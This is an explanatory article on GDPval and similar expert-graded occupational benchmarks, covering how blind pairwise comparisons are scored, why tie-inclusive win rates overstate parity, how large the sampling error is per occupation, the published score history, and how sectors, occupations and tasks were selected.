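# Expert-graded occupational task evaluations and what pairwise expert preference measures

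## What is an expert-graded occupational task evaluation?

An expert-graded occupational task evaluation is a test in which an AI system does a piece of professional work and people from that profession judge the result, usually by comparing it with a human expert's version. The work might be a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a sales forecast. The best-known example is GDPval, which OpenAI launched on September 25, 2025. It is named after gross domestic product because OpenAI drew the occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. *GDPval*, the paper that introduces the test (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues), describes 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations, which take an expert about seven hours each on average. The published scores are based on a "gold subset" of 220 tasks, five per occupation, whose prompts and reference files are public.

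The figure people usually quote from GDPval is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which an expert judges the AI's work to be as good as the human's or better. What we can infer about professional competence from such a rate depends on what the experts saw when they chose.

### One task from start to finish

The *GDPval* poster for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, includes a task for concierges. The task is set at a private golf club in Hawaii, where a secondary membership, the "hale club", lets incoming members and prospects stay on the property before or while they buy or build a home there. The concierges manage these reservations. The worker must write a standard operating procedure, as a PDF, that the concierge team will use as its official reference. It must show every step of making a reservation in the club's software, with screenshots. It must also be easy to follow,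 carry professional branding and work both in print and on screen.

The request comes with two reference files, which are documents that a task supplies for the worker to use. "Steps for HC Reservations.docx" holds the instructions and "Screenshots for SOP.docx" holds the images. The instructions already describe the booking process, so the worker only has to turn the two Word files into one clear PDF. That PDF is the deliverable, the finished work that the task asks for.

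The professional who wrote the task supplied one version of the deliverable, which serves as the human reference. GPT-5 produced the other from the same request and files. The task was one-shot, so the model could not ask a question, show a draft or revise after feedback.

Another person with experience in the occupation then acts as the grader. The grader receives the request, the reference files and both PDFs, with no label to show which PDF came from a person. The grader decides which one better fulfils the request, or whether the two are equally good, and writes down the reasons. A comparison in the gold subset took over an hour on average. This procedure is a blind pairwise comparison, although the blinding is imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the file names but left style and content unchanged, and they note that xAI's model Grok occasionally referred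 to itself as Grok.

Suppose one PDF has a more attractive layout and the other puts each screenshot beside the step it illustrates. The grader has to weigh both differences, along with anything else notable, and give a single verdict. The evaluation doesn't include having a concierge try to make a booking by following either PDF.

Other tasks call for very different products. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) describes one in which a mechanical engineer designs a test bench for a cable-winding system and submits a 3D model with a slide deck. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes another in which a police firearms training coordinator writes a formal report to the chief on buying new duty rifles.

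### From answer keys to whole deliverables

Older AI tests needed no experts to grade them. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), introduced in 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions across dozens of subjects, so a short program can compare each answer with a key. SWE-Bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, can also be graded automatically, by running the project's tests on the repaired code.

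Neither method works on the concierge's PDF. A script could confirm that the file is a PDF and perhaps that it contains all the screenshots, but not whether a new employee would find it easy to follow. No answer key could list every acceptable way to write it. Patwardhan and colleagues report that their graders often considered structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance as well as correctness. The team also trained an AI model to imitate the graders, but it has no internet access, can run only one programming language, lacks some fonts and handles sounds other than speech poorly. The team marked 12 of the 220 gold tasks as ungradable by this model and still recommends human experts.

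OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the post that launched GDPval, presents the test as the latest step in a progression. The progression starts with exams such as MMLU and moves to applied technical work, including fixing bugs (SWE-Bench), training machine-learning models (MLE-Bench) and working on research papers (PaperBench). SWE-Lancer then used freelance software projects, each priced at what a client had actually paid. GDPval expanded the range from software to dozens of occupations and had professionals judge whole deliverables. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, but the need for new tests was real. According to Transformer, models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were close to acing MMLU by autumn 2024, and a test that every strong model nearly aces is no longer useful for comparing them.

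*Remote Labor Index* (2025) took a different approach to evaluating paid work. It assembled 240 freelance projects from 23 domains of digital work and reported that the best AI agents could automate fewer than 3% of them. A month earlier, Claude Opus 4.1 had won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons on GDPval. These results do not contradict each other, because the projects and the definitions of success differ. A phrase like "performance on real work" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the grader had to decide.

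Newer tests use less tidy briefs. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that AA-Briefcase, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives models projects that would take weeks and scatters the facts across thousands of chat threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. The research firm SemiAnalysis built its GDPx test around simulated workplaces. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the firm objects that a GDPval prompt includes every detail the model needs, while in most jobs gathering context is a large part of the work.

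### Three questions for a grader

GDPval's headline scores come from asking graders which of two deliverables is better, so they measure the model's work only relative to the human's, however good or bad that is. If both booking procedures omit the step in which the concierge checks that a guest is eligible, the grader must still choose one or declare a tie, and a tie counts towards the model's win-or-tie rate. Patwardhan and colleagues say that their estimates of cost savings do not allow for the human deliverable being undesirable as well.

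*Does it meet these criteria?* The grader scores one deliverable on its own against a rubric, a list of separate criteria that are often weighted. A rubric for the concierge task might award points for the PDF format, each reservation step in its proper order, the placement of the screenshots and the branding. A reader can see where a deliverable lost points, but the score depends heavily on who wrote the rubric, and a high total can hide a fatal omission. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria on AA-Briefcase than any other model, but met all of them on just 3% of the tasks. GDPval's automated grader also uses rubrics, which experts wrote.

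*Would you accept it?* This question applies an acceptance standard, which is whether a client or supervisor would take the work regardless of how it compares with alternatives. For the golf club, the test is whether the head concierge would hand the document to the team. Patwardhan and colleagues once asked something close to this when they had other experts rate how fit for use GPT-5's losing deliverables were. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that the human's version was stronger but the model's would have served. A deliverable can therefore lose the comparison and still be usable. It could also win and be unusable, but the team re-examined only the losses, so the results don't show how many of the winning deliverables a supervisor would have sent back.

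### The claim that rests on the score

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) called GPT-5.2 Thinking, the variant that reasons at length before it answers, "our first model that performs at or above a human expert level". This claim was based on GDPval, where the model beat or tied what OpenAI called top industry professionals in 70.9% of comparisons, up from 38.8% for GPT-5.

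OpenAI limited the claim to "well-specified" knowledge work. It also estimated that the model produced its outputs at more than 11 times the speed of the professionals and for less than 1% of the cost, but concluded from this only that the model can help with professional work "when paired with human oversight". On the same page, OpenAI advises double-checking the model's answers for anything critical. One grader was delighted with a pair of deliverables that looked like the work of a staffed professional firm, but added that one still had minor errors to correct.

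The 70.9% "at or above" figure includes ties. Graders preferred the model's work in 49.8% of comparisons (the clear win rate), so about 21% were ties and graders preferred the human's version in about 29%. The 70.9% is a percentage of comparisons between pairs of documents. It does not mean that 70.9% of the deliverables were correct or that the model outperforms 70.9% of professionals.

The win-or-tie rate against human experts continued to rise, reaching 84.9% for the later model in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*. By July 2026, OpenAI had changed the measure it reported. The table of professional benchmarks in its *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives Elo ratings on a variant called GDPval-AA v2. Elo is the system used to rank chess players by their results against one another. The table has no win-or-tie rate against human experts, so the comparison with professionals still relies on the earlier rates.

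### From "preferred" to "competent"

Test designers use three terms to judge what they can conclude from a person's score: reliability, construct validity and predictive validity. A typing test for office staff is reliable if the same person gets about the same speed each time. It has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. If the employer advertises it as a test of secretarial skill, its construct validity is weak, because typing speed is at best a small part of that skill. The test has predictive validity if people who score well go on to do better in the job, for instance by producing more letters with fewer mistakes. A test can be perfectly reliable and still lack both kinds of validity.

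Now suppose that a grader prefers GPT-5's booking procedure to the concierge's. To get from that verdict to the conclusion that the model is competent at a concierge's desk work, one has to accept several further statements:

1. *The model's document would win again.* A second concierge, looking at the same two PDFs, would choose the same one. This is a matter of reliability, and with human graders the usual check is inter-rater agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues put it at 71% for GDPval, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a side.
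2. *It won on the substance.* The grader chose it because the steps were right and clear, and would not have been swayed by a smart cover page over a muddled procedure. Transformer points out that graders may give different weights to factual accuracy, aesthetics and usability.
3. *Better also means good enough.* The club could put the document to use without first repairing it.
4. *The task is typical.* Five tasks stand for the whole occupation in the gold subset, so doing well on them has to say something about the rest of a concierge's desk work.
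5. *The skill survives a worse brief.* Somebody had already written out the steps and taken the screenshots. A concierge who starts with neither has to question colleagues and work out what the document should cover. OpenAI gives a similar example from law, where a lawyer may need to talk with the client before deciding that a brief is the right approach at all.
6. *Good documents lead to good results.* With the model's procedure in hand, the team makes fewer booking errors or saves hours. This is predictive validity, and only data from outside the test can establish it.

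The second to fifth statements are all parts of construct validity, and any one of them could be false while the others are true. A model might write excellent procedures from complete notes but do badly without them. Or the graders might agree almost perfectly because they all like the same layout. The whole chain of statements also depends on the verdict coming from a person who knows the job, which is no longer a safe assumption when an AI model does the grading.

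OpenAI's qualified claim stops well short of the end of this chain. By saying "well-specified", OpenAI gives up the fifth statement, and its call for human oversight leaves the third in doubt. The phrase "human expert level" carries no such qualifications, so a reader who sees it without the surrounding paragraph will probably assume all six statements are true.

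## How do expert comparisons become a score, and what have the scores been?

To produce GDPval's 2025 scores, Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on each of the 220 gold-subset tasks, yielding three deliverables, or samples, per task. Three different graders then compared each sample with the human reference deliverable, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so scoring one model took about as many hours as a full-time employee works in a year, and the team scored seven models.

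A model rarely produces the same document twice from the same request, so the average of three samples better reflects its ordinary performance than a single sample would. Using three graders evens out some of the differences between professionals, who often disagree. The human work is not averaged in this way, because all nine comparisons for a task use one expert's single version. If that expert did a hurried job, the model benefits in all nine comparisons.

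### From verdicts to a percentage

When they calculate how well graders agree, Patwardhan and colleagues code a preference for the model's deliverable as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human's as 0. Suppose a model makes three attempts at the golf club's booking procedure and the graders return these (invented) verdicts:

| Model's PDF | First grader | Second grader | Third grader |
|---|---|---|---|
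| Attempt 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Attempt 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Attempt 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The model has three wins, three ties and three losses, and these nine verdicts can be summarized in three ways. Their codes average 0.5. The rate of clear wins is three out of nine, or 33%, and the win-or-tie rate is six out of nine, or 67%.

The headline score is the average over all tasks. Each task has the same number of comparisons, so each task can move the score by at most 0.45 points (one part in 220). Each occupation has five tasks, so occupations also count equally, whatever their size. Concierges, for example, count as much as general and operations managers, although Patwardhan and colleagues put the total yearly US pay of the two occupations at $1.8 billion and $477 billion. A GDPval rate therefore does not estimate the share of paid work that a model could do.

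### Why 50% is not parity

Imagine a model whose work is, on the whole, exactly as good as the experts'. Graders who choose a winner choose each side equally often. If they declare a tie in a share *t* of comparisons, the remaining 1 − *t* splits evenly and the model wins (1 − *t*)/2. Adding the ties gives its headline score:

win-or-tie rate at parity = (1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = 50% + *t*/2

If the score is wins plus ties and 20% of comparisons are ties, a model equal to the experts wins 40%, loses 40% and scores 60%. A model that wins 35% and loses 45% scores 55%. One could truthfully report that this second model "matches or beats experts in most comparisons", although graders preferred the expert more often than the model. The experts also match or beat the model in 65% of comparisons. Both figures can exceed 50% because both percentages include the same ties.

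Checking for parity therefore requires the tie share. One can either compare wins with losses or subtract half the tie share from the headline score and see whether the result is above 50%.

A model that wins or ties less than half of its comparisons has lost more than it has won, however many were ties. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, won or tied 47.6%, and graders preferred the human's version in the other 52.4%. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that models outperformed or matched the experts in "just over half the tasks", next to the figure of 47.6%. They changed this to "just under half" in the ICLR version. The corrected sentence is still imprecise, because 47.6% is a share of graded deliverables. Each task has nine verdicts, which may disagree, so the figure doesn't show on how many tasks the model usually beat the expert.

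In December 2025, OpenAI published enough detail to apply the formula to three models. The columns for ties, losses and parity below are calculated from its figures.

| Model | Clear wins | Ties | Losses | Win-or-tie rate | Rate at parity | "No ties" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 51.7% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 61.0% |
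| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% | 57.1% | 67.6% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 70.9%, above the 60.6% it needed for parity with the experts. Its lead is therefore about 10 points, rather than the 21 points measured from 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored only 3.2 points higher than Thinking on the headline measure, but the table shows a 10.2-point lead for Pro in how often graders clearly preferred the model's work to the expert's.

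OpenAI does not explain the "no ties" figures. Discarding the ties would give GPT-5.2 Thinking a win rate of 63.1%, which differs from its "no ties" figure. The label suggests that graders had to pick a side. If so, the comparisons that would otherwise have been ties split roughly evenly between model and human, as one would expect if graders saw little difference between the two.

### How much of the rise came from ties

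The headline rate rose by 32.1 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking. Clear wins account for 14.3 of those points and ties for the other 17.8. The share of comparisons that ended in a tie rose from about one in thirty to more than one in five.

The rise in ties may be partly because the model's work had become closer in quality to the experts', but that probably doesn't explain all of it. By the "no ties" measure, GPT-5 was 13 points below an even split and GPT-5.2 Thinking was 11 points above, so the two were about equally far from the experts. Closeness alone would predict similar numbers of ties. Perhaps GPT-5 lost on glaring faults that made the choice easy, whereas graders comparing two clean documents had only their taste to go on. It's also possible that the graders, their instructions or the grading form changed between the two rounds, which OpenAI neither confirms nor rules out.

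If graders had called ties as rarely for GPT-5.2 Thinking as they did for GPT-5, with the same balance of preferences, its headline rate would have been about 62% instead of 70.9%. The rise from 37.1% to 61.0% in the "no ties" row is a safer measure of progress, because it depends much less on how readily graders call ties. That is still a large gain for models released four months apart, and it takes them from worse than the experts to better.

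### The score history

All the rates below come from OpenAI, either from the 2025 paper or from its launch posts, and all use the win-or-tie measure.

| Published | Model | Win-or-tie rate | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.5% | Human experts |
| | o4-mini | 29.1% | Human experts |
| | o3 | 35.2% | Human experts |
| | GPT-5 | 38.8% | Human experts |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | Human experts |
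| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | Human experts |
| | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | Human experts |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 70.9% | Not stated |
| | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | Not stated |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% | Not stated |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | Not stated |
| | GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% | Not stated |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | Not stated |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | Not stated |

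The figures for GPT-4o, o4-mini and o3 probably include ties. They come from a table of "win rates", which Patwardhan and colleagues define as how often graders rated the model's work better, and that would exclude ties. But the same table gives GPT-5 39.0%, which is close to its win-or-tie rate of 38.8% and well above its 35.5% of clear wins.

In September 2025, a competitor's model scored highest on OpenAI's own test, almost nine points ahead of GPT-5. CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality* covered the launch and noted that experts still rated human work higher in at least half of the tasks, whichever model it was compared with. Patwardhan and colleagues described OpenAI's models as having improved roughly linearly over time up to then. Improvement then sped up. The rate rose by about 26 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and by 32 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, although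 extra ties inflate the second figure.

The growth since then is harder to interpret. In December, OpenAI attributed the 70.9% to "expert human judges". *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reports that the model matched or exceeded professionals in 83.0% of comparisons, but doesn't say who judged them. OpenAI also didn't say who judged the comparisons behind its April figures. Human experts may well have graded all of them, but OpenAI also had its automated grader by then, so readers can't assume they did.

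OpenAI also did not divide the later rates into wins and ties in the text or tables of its posts. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* captions a chart with "70.8 percent wins, 69.2 percent ties" for GPT-5.4, which cannot be right, as the two add up to 140%. The missing split matters less when the rates are this high. A model at parity would score 83.0% only if graders called a tie in 66% of comparisons, and 84.9% only if they did so in about 70%. No published tie share is close to that. If the graders were comparable to those of 2025, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were well past parity on these tasks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 67.3%, a tie share of 35% would be enough to erase the lead. That is high but possible, since the tie share on this measure has already risen from 3% to 21%.

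The split would also help explain why, as The Decoder points out, the standard GPT-5.4 scored higher than the more expensive Pro version. The standard GPT-5.5 also outscored its Pro version, by 2.6 points. In December, GPT-5.2 Pro had fewer ties and many more clear wins than GPT-5.2 Thinking. If this pattern held in 2026, the Pro versions could have won more comparisons outright than the standard models and still had lower headline rates.

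The series ends after April 2026. For GPT-5.6, released in July, OpenAI put forward a different test of professional work, Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long workflows in 55 fields. The top version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 53.6 on it. GDPval appeared only as its Elo-rated variant, GDPval-AA v2, on which Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 about level.

The tables in OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, have no GDPval row. The heading "Professional" covers AutomationBench, computer-aided design, web research, the transcription of string quartets and OpenAI's internal design and data-science tasks, among others. The last win-or-tie rate in this series of launch posts is therefore the 84.9% from April 2026, for a model that OpenAI has since replaced twice.

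### Reasoning effort and other settings

A GDPval score applies to a model in the particular set-up tested. Developers offer a setting for how much computation a reasoning model uses before it answers. Patwardhan and colleagues ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high effort. More effort raised o3's score by up to 4.3 points and GPT-5's by up to 6.1. The two models were 3.8 points apart in the paper's table, so the choice of setting could matter more than the choice of model.

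In another experiment, the team raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points without changing the model. They gave it a general prompt to check its files for errors before submitting them, improved the software around it, and had a second copy of GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. An office worker who types a short request into a chat window and accepts the first result should expect a lower win rate than the tuned one.

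The effort level varied across the published series. GPT-5.2 Thinking ran at "heavy", the highest level then available in ChatGPT Pro, while GPT-5.4 ran at "xhigh", which OpenAI describes as slightly higher. This change may explain some of the 12.1-point difference between them, but it is unlikely to explain most of it, because going from low to high effort raised GPT-5's score by only about 6 points.

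Differences in scores between companies are also hard to credit to the underlying models, because the models were run under different conditions. In 2025 the team used Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps, because these handled files better than the programming interfaces did. It ran OpenAI's models through OpenAI's interface, with web search, a tool for running code and many preinstalled software libraries. Each model arguably got the conditions that suited it, which is fair as a test of products. In April 2026, OpenAI specified the effort level for its own models but not for Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

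### Results by sector and occupation

The results behind the headline average varied widely by sector and occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models of 2025 came close to parity with the experts in Government, Retail Trade and Wholesale Trade, while every model had a low win rate in some other sectors. In some occupations several models were nearly level with the experts, and in others all seven did consistently badly.

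Such a breakdown is an unreliable ranking of jobs by exposure to AI, partly because occupations also differ in the kinds of task they contribute. The 2025 models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. An occupation whose five tasks are short will therefore look more automatable than one whose tasks run to several days, even if the models are equally good at both kinds of work. Results also varied by file type, with GPT-5 leading on plain text and Claude on every other type, but the team cautions that text tasks tend to come from different occupations than tasks with other media.

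The larger problem is the number five.

### How uncertain the figures are

A score based on a sample of tasks would have come out differently with other tasks. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for a proportion *p* based on *n* independent observations is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). As a rule of thumb for large samples, the score falls within about two standard errors of the true value 95% of the time.

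An occupation has 5 tasks and 45 comparisons. The nine verdicts on each task are not independent, because they share one request, one set of reference files and one human deliverable. If the expert's version is weak, the model will tend to win all nine. If all 45 verdicts were independent, the standard error near 50% would be √(0.25/45), or 7.5 points. In the extreme case where the verdicts within a task always agree, nine comparisons contain no more information than one, so *n* falls to 5 and the standard error rises to √(0.25/5), or 22 points.

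Actual verdicts fall between these cases. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if verdicts on the same task are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. With nine verdicts per task, the effective number of observations is the number of comparisons divided by 1 + 8*ρ*. The table shows the resulting standard errors for a score near 50%.

| Level | Tasks | Comparisons | *ρ* = 0 | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 1 |
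|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One occupation | 5 | 45 | 7.5 points | 16.7 points | 22.4 points |
| One sector of five occupations | 25 | 225 | 3.3 points | 7.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Whole gold subset | 220 | 1,980 | 1.1 points | 2.5 points | 3.4 points |

Graders often disagree about the same deliverable, so *ρ* must be well below 1, and the right-hand column is a worst case. But even in the middle column, the scores for individual occupations are very imprecise. A score of 50% with a standard error of 17 points is compatible with a true rate of either 20% or 80%.

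The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking on the headline score is many times larger than any plausible sampling error. Small gaps between the top models are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 1.9 points, but near 85% the standard error for the whole subset is between 0.8 and 2.4 points, assuming that OpenAI kept to nine comparisons per task. Some of the error cancels out when two models do the same tasks, but nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much without task-by-task results. The sector results, with standard errors of 7 or 8 points, are precise enough to tell a sector where models mostly lose from one where they are level, but not to rank Government against Wholesale Trade.

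A score based on only five tasks per occupation can mislead. Suppose the worst case again, in which a model is equally likely to win or lose each task in all 44 occupations. Each occupation's score is then like the number of heads in five coin tosses. By chance alone, 16 or 17 occupations would score 20% or lower or 80% or higher, including two or three where the model won or lost all five tasks. A reader could easily make up reasons why the model excels at one job and fails at another, even though its true win rate is the same in both.

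When all seven models do badly in an occupation, the work may be hard for AI, but one exceptionally good expert could also lower every model's score. All seven faced the same five requests and the same five human deliverables. Consistency across models is therefore less reassuring than it seems, and testing more models doesn't help with this because it adds no tasks.

Adding graders doesn't solve this either, because it reduces only the error from differences of opinion, not the error from the choice of tasks. Spreading the same 45 comparisons over 45 different tasks would lower an occupation's standard error to 7.5 points, whatever the correlation within tasks, without adding grading time. Using the full GDPval set, with 30 tasks per occupation, would lower the worst-case standard error from 22 points to 9. As long as the published scores are based on the gold subset, a win rate for lawyers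 or nurses covers only five legal or nursing tasks, and the model's work on each is compared with one person's.

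## Which work gets into the test, and how does that shape the result?

GDPval's score for nurses is based on five tasks, selected in several steps. Patwardhan and colleagues chose sectors by their share of GDP and occupations by total pay and by how "digital" the work is. Professionals then chose tasks from their own careers. Each step excluded some kinds of work, so the win rate covers only what remained.

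### From nine sectors to 44 occupations

The team kept the sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. The nine that qualified range from real estate at 13.8% to information (which covers film, publishing and news) at 5.4%, and together make up about three quarters of the economy. Construction, education, transport, farming, and hotels and restaurants did not meet this threshold, so the test includes no teachers or construction managers.

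Next, the team assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most of its workers. Within each sector, it ranked the occupations by total pay, roughly the number of workers times their average pay, and took the five highest that it classed as predominantly digital. Retail trade has only four, presumably because no fifth occupation passed the digital test, so the list has 44 occupations instead of 45.

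GDPval assigns each occupation to a single sector, which makes its sector labels misleading. General and operations managers work in every industry, but GDPval counts them under Retail Trade, along with pharmacists, private detectives and supervisors of shop workers. The strongest models of 2025 came close to parity in Retail Trade on 20 tasks from these four jobs, none of them from shop assistants or cashiers. Similarly, customer service representatives count as finance, and supervisors of office staff count as health care.

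The limit of five occupations per sector also treats occupations unequally. The fifth occupation in professional services is project management specialists, who together earn $109 billion a year. Another digital occupation in that sector with total pay of $100 billion would have missed the list, while concierges got in with $1.8 billion because there was less competition in real estate.

### How digital is a rental counter?

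Whether an occupation counts as digital depends on labels from an AI model. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's occupational database, describes each job as a list of short task statements. The team showed GPT-4o each statement with its occupation and sector and asked it to label the task 1 if it was "primarily digital/knowledge work" or 0 if it was "primarily manual/physical".

Some tasks matter more to a job than others, so the team weighted them. O*NET publishes ratings of how frequent a task is (*F*, up to 7), how important (*I*, up to 5) and how relevant to the occupation (*R*, up to 100). The team scaled these and took the average:

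task weight = (*F*/7 + *I*/5 + *R*/100) / 3

An occupation's digital score is the total weight of its tasks labelled 1, divided by the total weight of all its tasks. The occupation qualifies if its score is at least 60%.

Counter and rental clerks, who hire out equipment and take in items for repair or cleaning, qualified with 63.86%. O*NET lists 16 tasks for them, and GPT-4o labelled ten as digital. Half of the list is enough to show how it decided:

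| Task | Share of the job's total weight | GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| Compute charges and receive payments | 6.97% | Digital |
| Answer telephones | 6.62% | Digital |
| Explain rental fees, policies and procedures | 6.53% | Digital |
| Advise customers on use and care of merchandise | 6.52% | Digital |
| Recommend products and services | 5.67% | Digital |
| Greet customers and discuss what they want to rent | 6.65% | Manual |
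| Rent items, arrange services and accept returns | 6.39% | Manual |
| Inspect and adjust rental items | 6.38% | Manual |

The clerks passed by 3.86 points, and the lightest of their ten digital tasks weighs 5.67, so the occupation would have dropped out if GPT-4o had labelled any one of the ten as manual. Some of the labels are hard to defend. Advising customers on how to look after a rented item is labelled digital, but greeting them and discussing what they want is labelled manual, although both are conversations across a counter. Labelling both as manual would have lowered the clerks' share to 57%, and labelling both as digital would have raised it to 71%.

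The prompt offered GPT-4o two categories, and conversation fits neither, but GPT-4o usually classified it as digital. Registered nurses scored 81%, police supervisors 76%, and lawyers and customer service representatives 100%. Nurses don't do four fifths of their job at a computer, so the score measures how much of a job is not chiefly physical. OpenAI describes it similarly in its launch post, which refers to "knowledge work" instead of digital work.

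Patwardhan and colleagues checked their scores against a scheme by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, which rates occupations on five kinds of work. Jobs with higher digital scores rated higher on non-routine cognitive work and lower on manual work, so GPT-4o's scores distinguish mental work from physical work. But one of the scheme's cognitive ratings is for interpersonal work, so the check can't show whether the scores distinguish jobs done on a computer from jobs done by talking to people.

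*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) used a different model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to sort O*NET tasks into digital and physical, and reported lower figures. It classed legal work as 70% digital and architecture and engineering as 71%, whereas GDPval's figures were 100% for lawyers and 93% and 95% for its two kinds of engineer. The groups aren't identical, since legal work includes jobs other than lawyer, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the labels depend on the model and the prompt.

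This uncertainty affects few of the occupations that got in. A stricter threshold of 70% would have removed only counter clerks and recreation workers. The uncertainty could matter more for occupations that fell just below the actual threshold, some of which may have far larger payrolls than concierges.

### Who writes the tasks

The team recruited professionals through LinkedIn and direct outreach and accepted about one applicant in ten. Applicants needed fluent English and at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Most of the professionals lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. Each occupation had at least five professionals, who earned at least $40 an hour.

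The team also looked for a record of promotion and management responsibility. That is reasonable for lawyers, but an order clerk or concierge with such a record has probably moved some way from the job's ordinary work. In the golf club task, for example, the concierge writes a procedure for other concierges to follow, which is closer to a supervisor's work than to taking bookings. Seniority also makes the comparison harder for the models, because the task writers produced the human reference deliverables. The models would probably have won more often against an average employee's work.

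Writers first had to complete a practice task that satisfied the reviewers. Each writer then turned a piece of past work, or something similar, into a request with a finished deliverable and often reference files. OpenAI's models screened every submission and flagged tasks that didn't fit the occupation, didn't mainly involve a computer, lacked files or looked too easy, such as those that would take five minutes. The writers could overrule these flags.

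At least three people then reviewed the task, and tasks averaged five reviews. A generalist checked that it followed the project's rules. Someone from the occupation judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task met the team's standard. Most reviewers had also written tasks for the project.

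Judging that a colleague could do a task is weaker evidence than having a colleague do it. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which introduces a test of accounting work, describes the stronger check, in which independent experts who had never seen the tasks solved 20 of them using only the prompt and the files. They agreed with the reference answer on 19 tasks and disagreed about 3 of the 19 criteria for the remaining task. Disagreement would be harder to interpret for GDPval, because its tasks have many acceptable answers, but the same check could still reveal missing information. The writer of a GDPval task remembers the workplace it came from, so anything accidentally left out of the request gives the human side an advantage.

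### What the filters remove

Patwardhan and colleagues list most of the exclusions among their study's limitations. This table uses a registered nurse's job to show how much work the exclusions together leave out. The nursing examples are illustrations, not tasks the team considered and rejected.

| What GDPval leaves out | What that removes from a nurse's job |
|---|---|
| Physical and manual work | Giving injections, dressing wounds |
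| Tacit knowledge | Noticing that a patient looks worse than the readings suggest |
| Personal and confidential data | Working from real patient records |
| Proprietary software | Using the hospital's own records system |
| Communication between people | Handing over to the next shift, calming a relative |
| Tasks a colleague could not finish from the supplied files | Decisions that depend on knowing this ward or this patient |

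The remaining tasks mostly involve producing documents, such as a nursing care plan. A nurse with over 18 years' experience, one of the professionals who vouched for the health care tasks, praised them for requiring close attention to the physician's words, clinical accuracy and professional formatting, which are all qualities of good paperwork. The exclusions also make the 44 occupations more alike in the test than their titles suggest, because the parts of a police supervisor's job and a nurse's job that fit into a file are similar.

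Most of the exclusions probably favour the models. A language model can't dress a wound, so it would lose on any task that required it. The tasks also supply all the context, so the model doesn't have to find it. Screening out trivial tasks probably works against the models, because they did best on short tasks in 2025. The shortest task in the gold subset takes half an hour, which leaves out quick emails and look-ups.

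Some later users of the gold subset have cut it further. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports GDPval results on 201 of the 220 tasks, leaving out 19 that involve multimedia. Those 19 include at least three of the five tasks for audio and video technicians, so at most two remain to represent the occupation.

### How much of each job is left

Patwardhan and colleagues matched the gold subset to O*NET at three levels of detail:

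| O*NET level | In O*NET | In the gold subset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,470 | 208 | 14% |
| Work activities | 41 | 26 | 63% |
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71% |

The 1,470 tasks are presumably those of the 44 chosen occupations, since the whole database holds almost 19,000. That is about 33 tasks per occupation, and the gold subset covers fewer than five of them on average.

The abstract's claim that GDPval covers the majority of O*NET work activities is based on the middle row, which is more flattering. The claim is true, but the 41 activities are very broad. One of them is "Getting information", which nearly any office task involves. The count also pools all the occupations, so an activity appears to count as covered even if only one occupation's tasks involve it. Coverage of any particular job could therefore be much lower than the overall 63%.

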